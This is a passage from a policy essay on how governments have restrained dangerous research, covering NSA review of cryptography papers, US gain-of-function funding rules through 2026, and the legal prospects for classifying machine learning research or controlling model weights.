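Meanwhile the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up a study group of nine people, including Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how serious the danger was. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary trial in which authors would send their papers to the NSA when they sent them to a journal. The NSA would reply quickly and explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither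 the NSA's objections nor the committee's decisions would be binding. Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that theory and application are too close in cryptography to separate, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and Wallerstein reports that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Participation was high for a field with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. But the NSA worried that a single major breakthrough might escape review, and that by the time it objected to a paper, journals' reviewers would already have copies.

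In 1989, the NSA objected to a paper on fast ciphers for software that Merkle had written at Xerox, and Xerox agreed not to publish it. But the paper had already gone to outside readers. One of them passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, had already called the voluntary system a failure. Inman remembered it more favorably, telling Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and fell apart because people had found so many uses for cryptography. It probably worked at first because it required so little of authors, most of whom knew one another, and because the NSA's reviewers understood the mathematics.

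### What the NSA knew first

In 1980 Inman told Congress that none of the ideas academics had published so far were new to the government. He was more worried about what the same bright people might find in ten years. Some of what he said was true, but he couldn't show any evidence, so it was easy to dismiss as bluster.

The best evidence concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. Around 1990 Shamir and another Israeli, Eli Biham, published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and compares the results. Differences that appear more often than they would by chance give clues to the key. The attack easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it surprisingly well, and small changes to the tables inside DES made the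 cipher much weaker.

In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers of the Data Encryption Standard, explained that his team had known about differential cryptanalysis in 1974 and had chosen the cipher's tables to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for its choices secret, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers. The NSA had let IBM protect the public's cipher against this valuable secret attack, which academics took about sixteen years to rediscover.

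The NSA also made DES easier to break by pushing for a shorter key. It tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits (binary digits) to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key allows only 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key. Diffie and Hellman complained at the time that a rich government could build a machine to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

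In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the NSA had tampered with DES to weaken it, a denial that Corrigan-Gibbs considers misleading at best. Inman later said that the agency had wanted a cipher strong enough to protect companies from their competitors but not from a government determined to break it. That aim is coherent for an agency that both makes and breaks codes, but the NSA didn't explain it to the cipher's users.

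Inman later came to view the academics' work more favorably. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreigners adopted strong encryption much more slowly than he had expected, and that it did less damage to national security than he had feared. After hackers stole design data for the F-35 fighter, he said that, given the choice again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. Hellman regretted listening to his ego during the fight instead of trying to work out who was right.

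### Clipper and the export rules

By the 1990s the argument was mainly about software that companies wanted to sell. The State Department still treated most encryption programs as munitions, and the NSA advised it on licences. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) contains the agency's written answers to a reporter's questions. The NSA said it approved over 90% of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it, and that, as far as it knew, the export rules had not stopped any American company from using encryption at home or in its foreign branches.

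This approval rate leaves out products that companies weakened in advance or never tried to export. In 1992 software companies won quick approval for programs with 40-bit keys. DES allows 65,536 times as many keys. Many companies didn't want to maintain two versions, so American customers often got the weak one too. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 computers.

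The rules were even less effective against free software. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP, which gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption for their email. Copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without bringing charges. During the investigation, MIT Press published the code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed books.

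The Clinton administration tried another approach in April 1993 with the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of the key to each chip, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could get both halves and listen. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials hoped that large government orders would make it the standard. Civil liberties groups objected, and companies doubted that foreigners would buy a telephone whose keys the US government held.

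Then in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw. Each chip sent a block of data that identified it to the police, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to show that the block was genuine. The checksum had only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed, usually in less than an hour. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not find the key. Hardly anyone outside the government bought the chip, and the administration gave up on it.

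### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and officials told him he would need an arms dealer's licence. He sued in 1995. His lawyers argued that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, is speech, and that the licence requirement was therefore a prior restraint. The government answered that it was regulating what the code could do, regardless of any ideas it expressed.

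| Case | Decision | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Karn*, 1996 | A trial judge let the State Department block the export of code on a disk, although it allowed the same code in a printed book | An appeals court sent the case back after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein*, 1996 and 1997 | A trial judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing rules, old and new, were an unlawful prior restraint | The government appealed |
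| *Bernstein*, May 1999 | An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one | The court withdrew the opinion that September so that more judges could rehear the case |
| *Junger*, April 2000 | Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code | It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful |

The panel's reasoning in 1999 was narrower than people often remember. It held that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules lacked necessary safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought granting one would harm national security, they had no firm deadline for deciding, and courts couldn't review their decisions. The panel did not hold that all software is speech, nor did it prevent Congress from writing a better licensing law.

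The other judges never reheard the case, because the government changed the rules first. In November 1996 President Clinton had taken commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. The department allowed 56-bit exports if companies promised to add a way for the police to recover keys. In January 2000 it dropped most of the remaining limits. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review, and anyone could post free source code online after notifying the government. Bernstein continued his case until 2003, when the judge dismissed it because officials had said they would not enforce the remaining rules against him.

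No court has settled whether the government may require a licence to publish encryption code. The Supreme Court never took up the question. The best-known ruling in favour of the academics has no force as precedent, and the *Junger* court said the government can still regulate code because of what the code does, if the government has a strong enough reason.

### Why control failed

People usually credit companies, the First Amendment, foreign competition or the ease of copying mathematics. These didn't all matter at the same time.

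Commercial demand can't have had much to do with the academics' escape in the late 1970s. American exports of cryptographic devices were worth only $800,000 in the 1978 fiscal year and $1.8 million in the next. The law mattered more. Congress had never made private cryptography secret, and the government's own lawyers doubted that officials could use the export rules instead. Researchers also had a funder that was willing to resist the NSA, and newspapers that took their side. Even without a court ruling, the First Amendment made it risky for officials to prosecute a professor for giving a talk. (In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a general policy of leaving fundamental research unrestricted unless an agency classified it.)

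By the 1990s, business was probably the strongest force against government control. In 1983 the Federal Reserve was already moving $198 billion a day between banks by computer, according to a newspaper report that Pierce cites. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicted that strong encryption would soon add almost nothing to the cost of computer hardware. When people started to shop and bank on the internet, software companies had a reason to lobby for strong encryption that politicians of both parties could understand. Bernstein's court victories added to the pressure on the government, but Clinton's officials could have waited for the rehearing and might have won.

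Foreign expertise made the companies' argument against export controls much stronger, because an export ban protects the NSA's ability to eavesdrop only if foreigners can't get equally good encryption elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. A year later the US government chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, to replace DES.

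The ease of copying is only a small part of the explanation. It made the export rules almost useless against a determined person with PGP, but the NSA could tolerate some leaks because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and the rules kept that encryption weak for much of the 1990s. Officials could put pressure on a few large companies that needed licences to sell abroad, but they had little leverage over academics, who needed nothing from them except perhaps grants.

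## How is dangerous research in biology restrained without classification?

Biologists who work on dangerous viruses are easier to control than academic cryptographers. They usually need grants, a secure laboratory and samples of the virus, so officials have more ways to stop them before they have anything to publish. The government has restrained this research mainly by choosing what to fund, and has left the results unclassified.

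Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities, includes work that hardly anyone objects to, such as altering a bacterium so that it makes insulin. The dispute is about a small group of experiments that could enable a microbe to start a pandemic, usually by helping it spread between mammals, cause worse disease or infect a new species. In *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, Epstein (2025) thinks the ambiguity of the term "gain-of-function" complicated policy and public debate for a decade.

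Scientists do these experiments to learn which changes in a wild virus should worry health officials and to prepare vaccines. But the altered virus could escape, or someone else could follow the published method to make it and cause harm.

### The ferret experiments

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Few people had, because the virus didn't spread between humans and they probably caught it directly from birds. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to know whether it could change to spread between people. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Both produced altered viruses that travelled through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers most often use to study how flu spreads in people. Kawaoka worked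 with less virulent strains.

Fouchier announced his result at a flu conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had published it. He called the experiment "stupid" and the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Newspapers played up these remarks. He had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

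The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board had no legal power over the authors or the journals. In December 2011 it unanimously advised them to publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that certain authorised researchers would still get the full details under the plan.

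In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but accepted that governments and the public needed time to discuss it. The pause lasted about a year. It worked better than Szilard's 1939 plan for physicists to withhold their fission results, probably because nearly everyone who could do the H5N1 experiments signed it and nobody had to give up credit for a finished result.

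In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. Both research teams supplied more data and revised their papers, and the US government asked the board to look again. On 30 March the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

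The two sides disagreed partly about what Fouchier had made. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority now thought his mutations did not produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought the altered virus seemed as harmful as its natural parent, and that the paper would let someone misuse the work in the near future.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that health officials could look for the same mutations in wild birds, and feared that countries where H5N1 was common would stop cooperating if the United States withheld the information. The minority answered that wild viruses might evolve differently, and that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, also worried about accidents.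 *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* quotes his belief that the H1N1 flu of 1977 had leaked from a Russian laboratory.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May 2012. The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his revised manuscript to an American journal would export knowledge useful for biological weapons, and that he needed a licence under European Union rules. He applied under protest and got one in April, and *Science* published the paper in June. The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to establish that he had never needed a licence. The rules exempt basic scientific research, and the two sides disagreed about whether these experiments were basic. A Dutch court agreed with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question.

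### Why redaction failed

The board changed its mind partly because of the new data and partly because its first plan had turned out to be unworkable. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international way to pass the details to people who needed them, and that no agency was willing to take on the job.

If a health laboratory in Indonesia had asked for the withheld pages, somebody would have had to decide whether it had a good reason, check who worked there, and stop the pages from spreading further. No law gave any agency that task. Withholding the pages might also have removed their exemption from American export controls, which applies to fundamental research. In its own report, the board described "a critical need" for a system of controlled access and acknowledged that many of the difficulties were legal.

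Classifying the papers would have settled who was in charge, but it would have kept the details from most of the people the board wanted to reach, since foreign flu experts seldom have American security clearances. *One Study, Two Paths* also notes that classification could have undermined cooperation under the treaty that bans biological weapons, whose members need to be able to trust one another's research.

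It was also late to start keeping the work secret. The Malta audience knew that the experiment had succeeded, the journals' reviewers had read the manuscripts, and both teams had used what the board called well-known techniques. A capable virologist could have guessed much of what the board wanted to remove. Researchers also had no reason to expect their work to be withheld. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* points out that there was no precedent for withholding the results of a publicly funded project after submission.

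The board concluded that officials should look for such risks early in a project, not when a paper is ready to publish. For the next fourteen years the US government mostly tried to do that, mainly through its control of grants.

### From papers to grants

A March 2012 policy required agencies to check proposals for work with any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the work was likely to have one of seven effects, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, the agency had to weigh the risks and could refuse to fund it. Both ferret studies would have met these conditions.

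In 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for H5N1 research. An experiment that made the virus spread through the air had to meet all seven of the department's criteria before NIH could fund it. For example, the scientific question had to be important for public health, and there had to be no safer way to answer it. Epstein thinks the most important criterion was that the virus could plausibly arise in nature. If it could not, any outbreak would probably come from the virus escaping the research meant to guard against it.

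In 2014, government scientists at several of the best American laboratories shipped live anthrax that they thought they had killed, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. These accidents made promises about containment harder to believe, although none involved gain-of-function research. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had measured the risks and benefits objectively. Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a rival group, Scientists for Science, which replied that such research was safe and essential, and that nobody could calculate its benefits accurately because its results are often unexpected.

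The White House stopped funding some of the work that October. The table shows how the rules have changed since then.

| Rule | Research covered | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause, October 2014 | Projects expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals | The White House, though agency heads could exempt urgent work |
| Review process, 2017 | Projects expected to create or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | The funding agency, advised by a panel in the health department |
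| Policy of May 2024 | Dual-use work with listed agents, and work that could make any pathogen a pandemic threat | The scientist's institution and the funding agency, with higher review for pandemic threats |
| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research on any infectious agent or toxin | The president ordered a suspension, and agencies identified the projects |
| Policy of July 2026 | Work that could produce any of seven outcomes in any biological agent and seriously harm society | The White House bans the dangerous work, and one review body advises agencies on doubtful cases |

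The 2017 process ended the pause. It exempted surveillance and vaccine development, and the panel reviewed only a handful of projects. After COVID-19, critics pointed to American-funded experiments in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic. According to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the May 2024 rules cover more studies than before but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier.

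President Trump signed the executive order a day before the 2024 rules were due to take effect. It called for replacement rules within months, but the deadline had passed without them by September 2025. Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research, though it had by then suspended some work. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis.

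### The rules in late 2026

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that is likely to produce one of the seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species or tissues it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which immune systems might not recognise. Earlier rules had allowed most such work after a review.

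A scientist who applies for a grant must now state in writing whether the project might fall under the ban. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and plan how to avoid them. A single government-wide review body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency. The agency can fund the work only if the review shows that it isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. If a project unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Someone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years.

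The policy also lets officials influence publication without classifying research, but only when a scientist wants federal money. A scientist's safety plan can include limits on sharing information and an early warning to journals, and these limits can become conditions of the grant. Journals need only "consider" stricter review.

Much of this system was not yet in place in the autumn. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that suspended projects would stay suspended until NIH issued detailed requirements, and that agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. (The policy itself gives 120 days in one place and 180 in another.) In its list of rule changes, which had entries up to 16 November, Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for that guidance. So in practice, most of the restraint still came from the 2025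 suspension.

### Too weak or too strict

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist now at Stanford, has long argued for tighter rules. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that he gave the 2024 policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would learn so little about the risky projects. Epstein objects that the policy dropped the requirement that an enhanced pathogen could plausibly arise in nature.

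Lipsitch was less happy with the 2026 rules. He told *Science* that officials could apply them anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The older rules relied on lists of agents, which were easy to check but missed anything not on them. The new rules cover all agents but leave scientists to guess what counts as serious harm to society.

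Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious diseases. The tuberculosis projects support her concern. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it's unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, yet a scientist who studies how it resists drugs may easily produce one of the banned outcomes. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reported that the American Society for Microbiology has also warned that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks.

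Both sets of critics can be right. Because the rules depend on who pays as well as on how dangerous the work is, a cautious university can lose a useful tuberculosis project while a company using its own money does riskier work. In 2022 Boston University said that a controversial coronavirus experiment fell outside the federal review process because no federal money had paid for it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. The 2026 policy requires institutions that receive federal money to report such work once a year, but only encourages other laboratories to follow the rules. According to the policy, the government could not stop privately funded work altogether unless Congress acted.

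### Could the same controls work for machine learning?

Losing NIH's support can end a biologist's research programme, since NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Public funders could impose similar conditions on university research in machine learning, but companies fund the development of the most capable models.

Biologists also depend on buildings and materials that officials can inspect. H5N1 is a "select agent", one of the pathogens and toxins that American laboratories may hold only if they register with the government, regardless of who funds the work. Inspectors had visited both ferret laboratories. A machine learning researcher can rent computers by the hour, and nothing about the machines shows whether the model being trained on them is dangerous.

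Someone who wants to misuse a virus paper still has to get the virus or build it from synthetic DNA. New federal rules therefore require grant recipients to buy DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, starting on 13 July 2027. A similar rule for DNA-making machines starts that October. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress would need to act to extend screening to buyers without federal money. This physical step gives biology a chance to prevent misuse after publication, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only a computer to run it.

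Biology also has people whose job is to stop unsafe research. NIH introduced safety guidelines for genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) treats local biosafety committees as one of the three main parts of oversight, alongside the committees that protect human volunteers and laboratory animals. A virologist who wants to start a risky project expects to fill in forms and talk to a safety officer. Machine learning departments developed without anything comparable, so a funder that wanted to copy the biology rules would first have to find people to apply them.

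### Pathogen data and biological AI

The 2026 policy treats designing a pathogen differently from making one. A scientist may use a computer model to design new biological agents, unless the work involves an institution or person on a government list of foreign concerns. If the scientist then asks for money to make the agent, the ban applies. For AI itself, the White House promised only a group to monitor developments, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted.

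Some biosecurity researchers want to intervene earlier, by limiting the data that biological AI models learn from. These models find patterns in DNA or proteins much as a language model finds them in text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on genomes from across the tree of life, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, so that it would be bad at designing them. This makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, because anyone can train an open-weight model further on new data, and virus genomes are easy to find in public databases.

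A proposal published in *Science* in early 2026 would sort biological data into levels, like the safety levels of laboratories. Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to new measurements that link a virus's genes to dangerous traits, such as how easily it spreads or escapes immunity. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also makes separate recommendations for governing biological data and biological AI tools, and lists bills on biosecurity and AI.

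Concentrating on new measurements is sensible because nobody can recall genomes that laboratories worldwide have already copied. The measurements also come from the kind of experiment that public funders already control, so an agency could make restricted storage a condition of a grant. NIH has for years run controlled-access databases for human genetic data, with approved users and security standards. The biosecurity board had no similar system for the ferret papers in 2012.

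The objection from 2012 still applies. Health officials and vaccine developers may need the data quickly during an outbreak, often in countries whose scientists would have the most trouble getting approval. Controlled access would also have to cover models trained on the restricted data, because releasing a model's weights would release much of what it had learned from that data.

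## Could a government classify machine learning research by law?

Biology's rules mostly apply to publicly funded research, but companies pay for most research on the strongest AI models. To make that research secret, a government would need a law that binds people who receive no government funding. The United States has no law that clearly does this for machine learning. Congress could try to write one, but nobody knows whether the courts would uphold it. The government has more power over models than over papers, and it began to use that power in 2026.

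Suppose a researcher at an American AI company finds a training method that makes models much better at breaking into computers. The company paid for the work, did it on its own machines, and wants to post a paper about it online.

### Classification and contracts

The general rules for classification come from Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. An official may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A paper that a company produces on its own doesn't meet the second condition, however dangerous it is. An agency doesn't gain control of a paper by reading it, because the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research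 that isn't clearly related to national security.

The government can classify what it learns by using a published method. If the NSA tries the method and finds that it defeats a military network's defences, that finding belongs to the government and can be classified even though the paper describing the method is public.

Prosecutors could try using the Espionage Act of 1917, which protects information about national defence whether or not it is classified. But in 1945 a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry from public sources and sent them to Germany. The armed services had never tried to keep the information secret. A researcher who discovered a machine learning method independently, without ever seeing a government secret, would have a strong defence.

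People and companies can agree by contract to limits on publishing that the government couldn't otherwise impose. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had promised. The government didn't argue that the book contained secrets, but it still got his earnings from the book. A defence contract can similarly require a company to get approval before it publishes, or make the work classified from the start. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Publication restrictions in a defence contract cover only the work done under it, not the company's other research.

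Even the government's power to restrict publication by contract has limits. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a clause that would have let NIH stop Stanford researchers from publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. The judge held that funding the research didn't entitle the government to that much control over what scientists say.

### The Corson report and Directive 189

In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to unclassified papers just before an optical engineering conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew more than 100 of them. Officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American science. A National Academy of Sciences panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was already studying the problem, and it published *Scientific Communication and National Security* that autumn.

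The panel agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a lot of Western technology, but found that very little of it had come from universities and scientific journals, compared with spying and equipment purchases. It wanted the government to leave nearly all university research open and classify a small part. For a few projects in between, it proposed milder limits, such as having researchers send a manuscript to the funding agency when they submitted it to a journal. A project had to meet all four of the panel's conditions to fall into this grey area. The right-hand column applies those conditions to machine learning today.

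| The Corson panel's condition | Machine learning in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| The field moves fast, with little time between a discovery and its use | Yes |
| The work has direct military uses, or it is dual-use and concerns methods of production | Often, since a training method is a way of producing models |
| It would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit | Possibly for a rival today, if the work concerns cyberattacks, but not for most papers |
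| The United States is the only source, or the other sources are equally careful | Rarely for long, since Chinese companies release models only a few months behind the best American ones |

The last condition would exclude most machine learning papers. A result from an unreleased American model might meet it for a few months, which is a long time in this field, though short for classification.

President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, which made it federal policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government was to classify it. Agencies had to consider whether to classify a project before funding it. The directive left out the panel's grey area, so officials were not supposed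 to restrict a project they didn't think was worth classifying.

Scientists welcomed a policy based on classification because it is expensive and officials have to justify it. Officials can informally ask researchers to withhold "sensitive" results with almost no expense or justification. A university can also turn down a project if it knows in advance that the work will be secret. President George W. Bush's administration reaffirmed the directive in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, when pressure to restrict science was strong.

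The directive doesn't protect the company's paper, because it covers federally funded research and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work. It also allows any restriction set by statute. Because it is presidential policy, a later president can cancel it without asking Congress.

### Export controls and published work

Export controls are a more plausible way to restrict a company's research, because they apply to private property and technical knowledge. However, the Commerce Department's regulations exclude published technology, meaning technology the public can get without restrictions on sharing it further, for example from a library, a conference or a website. The regulations also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Congress separately exempted "informational materials" from the president's emergency powers over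 foreign trade.

A company that keeps its method secret is therefore more exposed to export controls than one that publishes it. If the method falls into a controlled category, the company may need a licence to explain it to one foreign engineer, but it needs none to publish the explanation. The department wrote the regulation and could try to remove the exclusion for published work, but that would require a licence to speak, which Bernstein fought in the encryption cases.

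In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the department announced the first export control on model weights. Most of this rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was about chips. But it would also have required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, with exceptions for companies from the United States and 18 close allies. The number of calculations is roughly

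6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

where a token is a word or a piece of one. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, had 405 billion weights and about 15.6 trillion training tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, a little over a third of the threshold.

The rule exempted published weights, however large the model, because published technology was already outside the regulations. The department also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks, partly because the best ones were less capable than the best closed models. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less computation than the largest open one, because there was little point in restricting a model when foreigners could download one as good. Six months earlier the NTIA, another part of the department, had advised the government to monitor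 open weights instead of restricting them.

As a result, a company might have needed a licence to send its weights to a single customer in India, but it could have put them on the internet for anyone to download without one. Cryptographers had faced a similar oddity in the 1990s, when the State Department let them export code in a book but not on a disk.

The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Officials complained that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by ranking them below the closest allies. So we can't infer much from the withdrawal about whether the new administration thought weights should be free to cross borders. A year later, the administration used export controls against a model itself.

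### Prior restraint

The First Amendment would make it hard for the government to get a court order stopping the company from posting its paper. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused, six to three, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that a former official had leaked. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In that case the government had classified the documents and owned them, two advantages it does not have with a company's paper.

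A paper on a training method would also struggle to meet Stewart's standard. It could cause harm only after somebody read it, spent money training a model and then attacked a computer, and defenders could read it too. The government would have a stronger case against a paper containing a working attack on the banking system. The standard is high, but it can be met, since the trial judge in the *Progressive* case did grant an injunction over the hydrogen bomb article.

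Weights may get less protection than papers. The courts that treated source code as speech reasoned that programmers read code and use it to explain ideas. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so the government could argue that they are a tool rather than speech. A developer would reply that other researchers study the weights and build on them, and that publishing them is part of sharing the research. The courts have not settled this question, and the answer could matter more for open-weight models than anything in the export rules.

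Congress could pass a law like the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear weapons information secret even when a private person creates it, but it would have to define which information is secret. A definition such as "all data concerning the training of dangerous models" would cover much of what students learn in the first year of a machine learning degree, because developers use the same mathematics to train models that translate recipes and models that write malicious software. A judge could easily find that too broad. The law might also be expensive. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a company whose methods Congress had classified could ask for compensation.

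A narrower law would have a better chance. Since 1999 it has been a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends it for a violent crime or knows that the student does. The law doesn't apply to ordinary chemistry textbooks. In 2010, in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court let Congress ban people from training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, but stressed that they were still free to speak independently of those groups. By the same reasoning, Congress could probably punish a researcher who deliberately taught an attack method to a hostile intelligence service, but it would be much harder to stop the same researcher from publishing.

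### Did officials threaten to classify AI mathematics?

The best-known claim that the US government was considering classifying machine learning research comes from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He and his partner, Ben Horowitz, made it on their podcast in July 2024 while explaining why they supported Donald Trump for president. They said they had warned Biden officials that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, could eventually mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics.

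Fortune printed Andreessen's account of the officials' reply, which he called verbatim. The officials supposedly told him, "we classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era", and said that those areas became state secrets and the research "vanished". They supposedly added that they could do the same for AI and would "classify any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he couldn't tolerate the idea that linear algebra might become a state secret.

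No recording, transcript or official note of the meeting has surfaced, and he didn't name the officials on the podcast. He told the story again that December on Bari Weiss's podcast, *Honestly*, this time recalling that the officials said they would do the same to the mathematics underneath AI if they decided they needed to. The gist is the same but the wording differs somewhat, so neither version can be trusted as a verbatim quotation. The later one also describes a possibility more than a plan.

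Weiss asked OpenAI's Sam Altman about Andreessen's claims the same month. Altman said he had been in meetings with the Biden administration and other companies, and had never heard anything like a plan to let only a few companies build AI. His account contradicts Andreessen's broader claim that the administration wanted to create a small AI cartel, but it doesn't settle what officials said about mathematics, and the two men may have been in different meetings.

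An official may well have said something like this, perhaps as a boast or a loose analogy, but it would still have been wrong about both history and law. After 1946, physicists kept publishing on most subjects, while weapons research continued in secret laboratories under a statute Congress had passed for that purpose. Biden's main order on AI, from October 2023, required companies to tell the government about very large training runs and share the results of safety tests, but it gave the government no power to classify mathematics. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

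### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an order that told the NSA and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not know the threshold in advance.

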